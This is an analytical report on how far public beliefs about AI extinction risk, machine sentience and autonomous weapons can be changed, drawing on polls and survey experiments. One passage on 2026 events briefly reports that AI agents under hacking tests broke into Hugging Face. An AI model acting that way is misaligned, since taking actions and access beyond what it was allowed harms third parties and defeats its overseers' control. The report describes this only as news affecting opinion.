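# How far public beliefs about AI risk can be changed: evidence on autonomous weapons, machine sentience and human extinction

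## What it means for a belief about AI risk to change, and how change is measured

Public beliefs about AI risk are the views that people outside the field hold about the harm artificial intelligence (AI) could do and about what kind of thing an AI system is. Pollsters measure these views, and researchers try to change them by giving people new information, describing the same facts differently, changing who presents them, or holding long discussions. A belief's malleability is how much it changes in response to such efforts and how long the change lasts.

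Researchers have studied three of these beliefs with experiments as well as polls. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. A pollster might ask, "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next hundred years?" Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asks US adults whether any robots or AIs that exist today are sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka described a planned strike on insurgents to 999 Americans in 2022 and asked whether the commander should send a remote-controlled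 drone or an autonomous one.

These questions measure different things. The ones about extinction and sentience measure factual beliefs, which are views about what is true or probable, even if nobody can yet check the answer. The drone question measures a choice. That choice may reflect both a factual belief about which drone would hit more civilians and an attitude, meaning a favourable or unfavourable feeling towards machines that kill. Policy preferences are different from all of these because they are views about what governments should allow, fund or ban.

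The late 2024 survey shows why beliefs about AI should be distinguished from support for policies. Only 17% of respondents thought that sentient AI existed, but 66% of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing it. Most supporters of the ban were therefore not motivated by a belief that sentient AI already exists. A campaign could double the 17% without changing support for the ban. Finally, salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, or how high people rank it without prompting. Someone may think extinction is quite likely but never mention AI when a pollster asks what the country's most important problem is.

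### Objections that better technology could remove

How far an opinion can move depends partly on the reason behind it. Following earlier writers, Rosendorf and colleagues divide objections to autonomous weapons into contingent and non-contingent ones. A contingent objection rests on a limitation of present technology, for example that the machine cannot reliably tell a fighter from a farmer, and better sensors and software could remove it. A non-contingent objection would survive any such improvement, because the objector minds handing a decision to kill to a machine at all. The worry that nobody would answer for a wrongful death can be either kind. A new rule could satisfy someone who only wants somebody to be legally liable, but not someone who thinks justice requires a culprit who chose the target.

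In a 2020 Ipsos poll cited by Rosendorf and colleagues, 66% of those who opposed autonomous weapons said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about malfunctions. The first and last figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some opponents both objected on moral grounds and worried about malfunctions. A more reliable weapon would address only the second objection. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so a better test is to vary the error rate that respondents read about and see whether their opposition falls, as the drone experiment did.

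The same distinction applies to sentience. In Pauketat and colleagues' representative sample, 45% said no existing AI is sentient, but only 25% said sentient AI is impossible. So at least 20% of respondents denied that today's AI is sentient without ruling out that future AI could be. New technology could change these respondents' minds, but it is much less clear what could change the mind of someone who thinks only living things can feel.

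### Why survey answers move

People who read a paragraph about AI may then answer questions differently from people who did not read it, but this does not necessarily mean that they have changed their minds. There are two possible explanations, and the older one suggests that less has changed than it seems.

Survey answers change a good deal even when nobody is trying to change them. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected from coin-tossing. Answers from the first interview also predicted answers in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should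 have been the better predictor.

Converse concluded that the public on a given issue consists mostly of people with firm, stable opinions and people who answer more or less at random. Answers of this second kind are now called non-attitudes. His model almost perfectly fitted the responses to one abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power. It fitted the other questions a little less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

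Other scholars replied that most people do have stable "true attitudes" and that vague questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, accept neither view. They think that most people have too many opinions on an issue, where Converse thought they had none. Their model, which one can call opinion sampling, has three axioms:

1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, where a consideration is any reason for favouring one side.
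2. They answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment.
3. Which considerations are salient is partly a matter of chance, but those that a person has thought about recently have a better chance.

One of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. As far as the interviews show, nobody had persuaded the teacher in between; a different thought had come up first. When interviewers asked people to talk through an issue before answering, about three quarters voiced some conflict or ambivalence. The coding of these remarks was rough, with coders disagreeing on 10% to 15% of cases, but it still helped predict whether people would repeat their answers. Among respondents who explained themselves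 after answering, those whose remarks all pointed one way gave the same answer a month later 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. The few whose remarks were evenly split did so 50% to 59% of the time.

Opinion sampling also explains framing effects, which are differences in answers caused by how the same issue is presented. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question brought fairness to mind without giving any new information about communist reporters.

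The same may be true of opinion on AI. In the representative sample from late 2024, 48% reported none of the experiences with AI that the researchers listed, such as talking with one. People who have thought little about a subject have few considerations to average, so their answers should be easier to change.

The other account is belief revision. Here people start with a real estimate, meet evidence and adjust. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how a rational person would do this, works in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

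posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those before the evidence and the posterior odds those after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Imagine a warning from AI engineers that readers judge to be 2.11 times as likely in a world where AI will cause extinction as in a world where it won't. Here is what the warning should do to three readers who agree about its weight but start from different places:

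| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.111 | 10% | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 | 2.11 | 68% | 18 points |
| 90% | 9 | 18.99 | 95% | 5 points |

Equal evidence produces unequal shifts in percentage points, so the table doesn't show that the reader in the middle is more gullible than the other two, or that the reader who began at 5% was resisting. The table gives the probability each reader assigns, whereas a poll gives the share of people who say yes. If that share rises from 5% to 10%, a few people may have changed their answers completely while everyone else kept theirs.

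Opinion sampling and belief revision should produce different patterns of change. If a text worked only by bringing a thought to mind, its effect should fade as other thoughts return. Even a poor counter-argument should undo it easily, because it only has to be the more recent thing the person has heard. The effect should also be largest among people with mixed feelings. Zaller and Feldman cite a study of question order in which people who were both ambivalent about an issue and strongly concerned with it shifted by 19 points on average, while the others did not shift at all. If people have instead revised a belief, the change should persist when they are asked again later in different words, and a counter-argument should reverse it only to the extent that it discredits the evidence.

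A lasting shift in opinion is evidence of belief revision, but durability does not settle the question. A real revision can fade because people forget good evidence. Opinion sampling can also produce a lasting shift, if a striking fact permanently joins a person's stock of considerations.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, found that support for autonomous weapons rose when respondents read that they were more effective than other weapons or would protect American troops. He wrote that opinions on such an unfamiliar subject may be non-attitudes, and that it was too early to say the weapons offend the "public conscience", a phrase from the law of war. Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, whose earlier survey had found widespread opposition, replied that Horowitz, in describing the weapons, had told respondents to think about short-term military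 need and leave humanitarian concerns aside. She took the shift to show what people say when they disregard their consciences.

Horowitz showed that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context, and he claimed little more than that. But as he acknowledges, he did not test descriptions in which the weapons performed worse, and reminding people of only one consideration does not show how they weigh it against another.

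### How researchers measure a change

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to receive different texts or questions, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to what they received. This method compares group averages, so it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

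Random assignment does not make a sample representative. When Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to volunteers from Prolific, an online platform that many experimenters use, 11% said that sentient AI exists, compared with 17% in the representative sample. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. An experiment on Prolific can still show that a text changes its readers' beliefs, but the starting level of belief and the size of the change may not be the same in the general population.

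In a before-and-after study, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after an event, usually without a comparison group. One such study looked at a Harvard talk on extinction risk. The design suits events that are hard to randomise, but it has a serious weakness. A count of people who "changed their minds" will find some even if the event had no effect. Seven in twenty of Converse's respondents switched sides between interviews without any persuasion from the researchers. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites an intervention that shifted 16.6% of those who had opposed legal personhood for AI. To judge that figure, we need to know how many opponents would have switched if researchers had simply asked them twice.

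Repeated polls usually question new people each time, so they can show that a population's beliefs have changed but not why. The Sentience Institute compared its 2021 and 2023 surveys on 93 measures and found significant changes in nine. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys and may have caused some of these changes, but the surveys can't separate its effect from that of other events in those years. Some of the nine changes may also be due to chance. With the usual 5% threshold and no correction for multiple tests, 93 comparisons would yield four or five significant results on average even if no beliefs had changed.

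A demand effect occurs when respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher or speaker wants. Rosendorf and colleagues concede that one of their questions, about approval of drone strikes, might have made the remote-controlled drone look like the respectable choice. They reply that the question did not specify a type of drone, and that people worry less about appearances in online surveys than in telephone surveys. Random assignment does not remove the problem, because a text that favours one side can also show respondents which answer its author wants.

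Demand effects can be hard to tell from opinion sampling. In 1986 one newspaper poll put President Reagan's approval among black Americans at 37%, and another put it at 23%. The second poll used black interviewers, who told respondents that the study was about the attitudes of black Americans. Respondents may have hidden their real opinion of Reagan from these interviewers, or, as Zaller and Feldman suggest, the setting may have given more weight to one set of considerations, so that respondents were sincere in both polls.

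Many experiments report their results as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an answer in one group divided by the odds in another. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. In the experiment on communist reporters, 37% of one group agreed and 73% of the other. The share who agreed about doubled, but the odds ratio is about 4.6 (73/27 divided by 37/63). Readers who take this to mean that 4.6 times as many people agreed will badly overestimate the effect. Odds ratios are still useful because they account for the fact that a shift from 5% to 10% takes more evidence than a shift from 50% to 55%.

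These numbers were all taken minutes after someone read a text, so they cannot show that a change lasted. To test that, researchers need a delayed follow-up, asking both groups the original question again days or months later, preferably with nothing nearby to remind them of the text. Some people always drop out, and those who return may not be typical. Rosendorf and colleagues reached 836 of their 999 participants a month later, which is a good rate, but they asked about human dignity and did not repeat the question about the drones.

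## What polls show about extinction fears, by question wording and by year

The share of people who appear to fear extinction from AI ranges from 9% to 73%, depending on the question. Country and year explain part of that range, but two polls of Americans from September and October 2026 still differ by 40 points.

Pollsters have asked about extinction from AI in at least eight ways. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *AI* (2026) both report how many Americans are concerned, but their questions describe the threat differently. The research firm Public First asked people to grade the risk in a poll for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked whether the risk was high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *25%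 of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports how many voters think extinction is likely.

Other questions mention priorities or dangers besides AI. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, gives the share of people who agree with the statement. That statement, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people chose likely causes of extinction from a list, while Rethink Priorities asked people to name causes without a list.

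| Question | Respondents | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| See at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | US adults, September 2026 | 63% | The Blaze |
| Agree with the CAIS statement | US adults, 2023 | 59% | Rethink Priorities |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | US adult citizens, spring 2026 | 45% | YouGov |
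| See a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | US adults, October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| Pick AI from a list of causes of extinction (up to three choices) | US adult citizens, August 2025 | 16% | YouGov |
| Name AI as a cause of extinction without a list (three answers) | British adults, summer 2024 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |

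### What the different questions measure

Quinnipiac asked about whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can sincerely be concerned about that. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", which sets a higher bar. The answer options may also matter. 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Leaving out the unsure would raise YouGov's figure from 45% to 55%, so the difference in unsure responses explains at most ten of the 28 points between the polls.

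The polls were also six months apart, but the 73% does not necessarily show a surge in fear over that period. Questions about what could happen were already producing figures this high three years earlier. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, reported that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity's existence.

When a poll offers several levels of risk, the share of people counted as worried depends on which levels are included. In a Public First poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) counts all three groups, but people who see a moderate risk may not be terrified. Without them the total is 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk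 in the ABC poll a few weeks later, so the two polls gave similar results for similar levels of perceived risk.

Pollsters can avoid such labels by asking for a number. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who answers 15% could truthfully tell other pollsters that they are concerned, that the risk is moderate and that extinction is not likely. The same beliefs could therefore produce much of the spread in the table.

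When a poll asks for a percentage, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million must either type a string of zeros or choose between 0% and 1%, and 1% is ten thousand times their estimate. Others may write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Pollsters could make very small chances easier to express by asking for odds of "1 in N" and listing familiar risks for comparison. The 15% median may be partly due to the lack of such help.

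The CAIS statement mixes a belief with a policy preference, so agreement with it is a poor guide to how probable people think extinction is. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still agree because a small chance of losing everyone is worth reducing, and someone who thinks it fairly likely may disagree because pandemics seem more urgent. In Rethink Priorities' original survey, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, while the AI Policy Institute reported 70% agreement among voters in the same year.

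Earlier questions in a poll seem to affect answers about extinction less than one might expect. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. It had just asked them about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have alarmed people. After feedback from readers, YouGov polled another 1,000 people. It moved the pause question after the extinction questions, listed eight other possible causes of extinction beside AI and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. In both polls, 46% said they were concerned.

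YouGov also randomly varied how it described the pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited an open letter by more than 1,000 technology leaders, and 60% when it also included what critics of the letter said. With roughly 330 people per version, chance could explain differences this small. The version with only the letter had drawn 69% support in the larger poll earlier that month. That 8-point drop between polls was larger than any difference between the wordings, perhaps because the surrounding questions and the sample had changed.

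Naming a cause, however, does seem to raise concern. Early in the smaller poll, before any cause had come up, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about a world war doing so. If these answers reflect probabilities, they are illogical. YouGov calls them an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event, such as extinction by nuclear weapons, as more likely than a broader one that includes it. A more charitable explanation is opinion sampling, in which naming a cause gives people a reason for concern that they had to think of themselves when asked the general question.

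Concern about AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Compared with the 46% concerned about AI, 42% were concerned about an act of God ending humanity and 25% about an alien invasion. Some people express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster mentions, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine.

### What people name without a prompt

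Far fewer people name AI as a cause of extinction when they have to come up with the causes themselves. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 9% of Britons would mention AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, had earlier used the same method and found that 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI.

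When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction in 2023, 17% picked AI. People picked about two causes each from the list but nearly always wrote down three when they had no list, so one would expect lower figures with the list. This was true of climate change (38% with the list, 58% without) but not of AI. Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons. People may find extinction from AI plausible but not think of it, or they may think of it and leave it out for fear of looking silly. In both cases, a list would lead more people to name AI, because it reminds them of AI and shows that AI is an acceptable answer.

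A limit of three choices can also distort comparisons between groups. In YouGov's American list poll from August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. This does not necessarily mean that Republicans were more afraid of it, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change. Only 12% of Republicans did so, which left them more room for other causes. Rethink Priorities makes the same point about supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, who seemed the most likely of any British voters to name AI.

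Fear of extinction also has little connection with whether people rank AI as a top political issue. Jain's figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In that poll, 27% called extinction likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% called extinction likely but left AI off that list, about 2% did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely therefore treated AI as a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. These rates are close, though rounding makes them imprecise.

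Jain writes in the title that these voters "don't care", but they might think that no politician can do anything about AI, or that the danger is too distant to affect their vote this year. Still, people who had thought hard about extinction and concluded that it was likely would probably mention it more often than these voters do, so many of the 27% may hold the belief only loosely.

### Why some people reject the CAIS statement

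To find out why people disagree with the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans on Prolific in 2023 and asked them to explain their answers. Two researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could contain more than one reason, or none of these:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
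| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common reason for disagreeing concerns how AI ranks against other risks and leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Many people objected to putting AI on a level with nuclear war or pandemics, and others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Some of them might have agreed with a sentence that only called for reducing the risk. Younger people gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%, an odds ratio of 2.0). The researchers found this age difference in an exploratory analysis and call for a larger study to confirm it.

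Fewer than a quarter of respondents said outright that AI would not cause extinction, and some of them were worried about AI for other reasons. One expected governments to use it against their own people.

The "not yet" answers depend on the current limits of the technology, like the objection that today's drones cannot tell fighters from civilians. One person pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down text messages. People who gave these answers could change their minds as the technology improves. Some of those who expect humans to stay in control might also change their minds if an AI system escaped control. The two reasons together account for at most 30% of the 342, or about 9% of everyone in the survey, so agreement with the statement would rise by only about nine points even if all of these people changed their minds.

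Only 5% (17 people) thought that AI was not capable of causing extinction. They included people who doubted AI's intelligence or independence as well as people who said it had no consciousness or emotions. Fewer than 2% of all respondents rejected the statement on any of these grounds, so changing people's minds about machine sentience would probably have little effect on support for the statement. Lack of sentience is also a weak reason to dismiss the risk, because a machine could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything.

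As with the Ipsos poll on autonomous weapons, these are the reasons people gave, and Rethink Priorities warns that they may not be their real reasons. Some people may have several objections, so they may keep disagreeing after hearing a good answer to the one they mentioned. The sample came from Prolific, and the researchers did not weight it to match the population.

### How liberals and conservatives have diverged since 2023

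Measuring whether fear has grown requires the same pollster to ask the same question at different times. Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI are rare. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few that bear directly on extinction. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about this, compared with 45% in the spring of 2026, when YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens almost the same question.

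But liberals' and conservatives' levels of concern had begun to diverge. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If each poll included about 300 liberals, chance alone could produce a change of about ten points, so the 19-point rise is probably real.

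The figure for liberals rose 19 points, but the national figure had not moved by the spring, possibly because liberals are a minority. If they make up a quarter of adults, their rise adds less than five points to the national total, not much more than the spring poll's 3.8-point margin of error. Part of the rise may also have come after the spring.

In 2021, Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward reported that conservatism predicted aversion to AI in consequential roles. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) also begins with the right more wary of AI. Pew has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

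| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 points |

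The 2021 finding was correct for its time, but lasting differences in temperament between left and right cannot fully explain a link that reversed within five years.

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI and concluded that the subject did not appear to be partisan. The data, which Travis M. presents in more technical detail, date from October 2025, close to when the two parties' levels of concern crossed. Finding no difference that year is what one would expect from Pew's trend, and it does not show that politics has no bearing on attitudes to AI.

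Pew's question is about daily life rather than extinction, but the concern it measures rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats between 2023 and 2026, almost exactly as much as concern about extinction rose among liberals in YouGov's polls. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026. Liberals seem to have become more negative about AI in general, and their fear of extinction may be part of that rather than a response to arguments about extinction.

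Conservatives followed a different pattern. Pew's measure of concern about AI in daily life fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while YouGov found no change in conservatives' concern about extinction.

One explanation for the divergence is that people follow their party's leaders. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development, which gives Republicans reason to worry less and Democrats reason to worry more. This only partly fits the timing, because although concern among Democrats was the same in 2023 and 2024 and rose afterwards, concern among Republicans had already begun to fall by 2024, before Trump returned to office. The divergence may also have depended on who gave the warnings. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not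 to conservatives.

Some of the change may have happened without anyone changing their mind about AI. YouGov and Pew did not follow a fixed group of liberals over these years, so if people who were already worried about AI became more likely to call themselves liberal, concern among liberals would rise. This could hardly explain the whole 19-point change, but it may have contributed.

The partisan divide also varies with the question. In a poll from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was 16 points in the ABC poll, where 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at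 least a moderate risk, and 17% of each group thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

The conservative outlet The Blaze and *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, from the liberal outlet Talking Points Memo, both stressed how little the two sides differed in the Politico poll. They are right that fear of extinction is common on both sides, but that poll alone doesn't show how far liberals have moved since 2023.

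### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

Events in 2026 gave people new reasons to worry. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, another AI company, and said that the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

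Several polls followed Amodei's essay within weeks. Politico's began the day after the essay appeared. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's 73% came at the end of the month. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

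High figures after the break-in and the warnings do not show a rise unless the same question produced a lower figure before them. Most of these polls used their own wording, and the 2023 polls show that some wordings produce high figures in any year.

Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about whether AI would do more good or harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected more harm, and in September 53% did. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes the March figure as an 11-point rise in a year. So pessimism about AI grew before the break-in and the warnings, then stayed level while they were in the news. This suggests that the events didn't make Americans more negative about AI in general. They may still have affected fear of extinction, because people can become more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to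 make their daily lives any worse.

Quinnipiac University also asked which danger concerned people more. Even two months after AI agents had broken into a company, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Without an earlier reading, we can't tell whether the 33% was an increase.

The divide between left and right had also opened before July, so the summer's events can't have created it, though they may have widened it. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race, without specifying AI, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. Pew's 2026 figures, the first to show Democrats more worried than Republicans, come from a survey conducted from 22 to 28 June, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

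The break-in and warnings could still explain part of the rise in liberals' fear of extinction. YouGov's two readings for liberals are more than three years apart, so they don't show when the rise took place. If it was steady, liberal concern would have gone up by about one point between July and September even without these events. If most of it came in those months, the events are a much more likely cause.

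Even then, other explanations would remain. During the same months, candidates in the midterm election campaign argued about AI, jobs and data centres, and Trump publicly dismissed the warnings. Any of these could have made liberals more worried, and they influenced one another, since the parties came to argue over the warnings too. Outside an experiment, people also choose their own news, so those who followed the break-in closely may have been more worried about AI to begin with.

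The headlines may also have raised concern only by bringing extinction to mind, in which case concern should fall once the headlines stop. Polls from September and early October 2026 were taken too soon to show whether it does. YouGov could test this by repeating its question about the end of the human race in a month with fewer such headlines and reporting the answers of liberals and conservatives separately.

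## Experiments on autonomous weapons

Public opinion about autonomous weapons may matter legally. The Martens Clause, a provision of the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, forbids means of warfare that go against the "dictates of public conscience". Interpretations of the clause differ, but campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite polls as evidence that the weapons violate the public conscience. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how firmly people oppose the weapons, so researchers have tried to change their minds.

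In May 2013 Charli Carpenter, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov. The university's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports that 55% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons (39% strongly) and nearly 20% were not sure. Opposition was 73% among active-duty military personnel, but a sample of 1,000 adults would normally include only a handful of them.

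Five years later, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* found a similar result, with 61% against using the weapons in war and 22% in favour. Opinion varied widely by country. Indians supported the weapons by 50% to 37%, Israelis split evenly, and Americans opposed them by 52% to 24%. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinates, commissioned the poll, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019).

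### Whether the name or the movies cause the opposition

Critics had accused the campaign of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter tested this by randomly giving half of her respondents that phrase and the other half "fully autonomous weapons". The two groups answered similarly. With about 500 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of six points, so the result rules out a large effect of the wording but not a small one.

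Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the influence of science fiction and described the results in Good Authority, a political science website. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and television series they had seen, including several with murderous robots. Half answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, which should have brought the films to mind, and the other half answered them afterwards. The order made no significant difference overall.

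People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and this link was stronger when they had just been asked about films. Carpenter and Young conclude that fiction influences its keenest fans and hardly anyone else. The effect of asking about films first is more informative than the overall link between viewing and opposition, because the researchers randomised the order of the questions. They could not randomise how many films people had watched, and fans may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons.

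### Whether polls reveal a public conscience

If the name has little effect, people may be reacting to the weapons themselves, but their answers could still depend on what they imagine the weapons would be used for. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked one group a version of Carpenter's question, and 48% opposed the weapons while 38% supported them. Support was higher in the groups that read about military advantages.

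Rivalry seems to have a similar effect. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms go away once they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons. A 2018 survey cited in *Adopting AI* (2023) found a smaller change than Horowitz described, with support for developing AI for warfare rising from 30% to 45% if adversaries were developing it too.

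Carpenter did not think such changes counted against the public conscience. She compared the question with torture, which some Americans accept when a survey describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture works. Even in those surveys, most Americans still opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency. In her view, people can have a moral objection even if they would set it aside in an invented emergency, and the best guide to that objection is what they say before anyone suggests a reason to set it aside.

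She also asked respondents to explain their answers. Opponents worried about malfunctions, machines without a moral conscience, and dictators using the weapons against their own people. Supporters mostly wanted to save American lives. In another article for Good Authority, Carpenter reported that few supporters expressed concern for foreign civilians and almost none thought the weapons might reduce war crimes. She argued that the Martens Clause is about moral beliefs, so a preference based on national interest should not count against it.

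Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that a plain question isn't neutral either. A pacifist will oppose autonomous weapons because they are weapons, and pollsters will count that person as an opponent of autonomy. Asking for reasons only partly helps, since people find moral attitudes hard to put into words. He also saw nothing in the Martens Clause that would rule out weighing costs and benefits as part of a judgment of conscience.

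Horowitz also argued that when a government decides whether to build autonomous weapons, its leaders will explain why the country needs them, and people will respond with those explanations in mind. Opposition that exists only when nobody has argued for the weapons may be gone by the time the government decides. He thought anyone claiming to speak for humanity's conscience should have to meet a higher standard than that.

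Carpenter and Horowitz can both be right about their data, because Carpenter measured where opinion stood and Horowitz measured how easily it changed. But their conclusions go beyond the data. Horowitz showed that opinion changes, but people can change their answers for moral reasons, so this does not show that conscience plays no part. Carpenter treats the unprompted answer as an expression of conscience, but for people who have barely thought about the subject, it may only be the first consideration that came to mind. Giving people a humanitarian reason to accept the weapons would help test these interpretations, but neither study did so.

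### An experiment with drones that make mistakes

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reports a drone experiment from June 2022. Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a nearby village, and its commander had to choose between a drone with a remote human pilot and an autonomous one.

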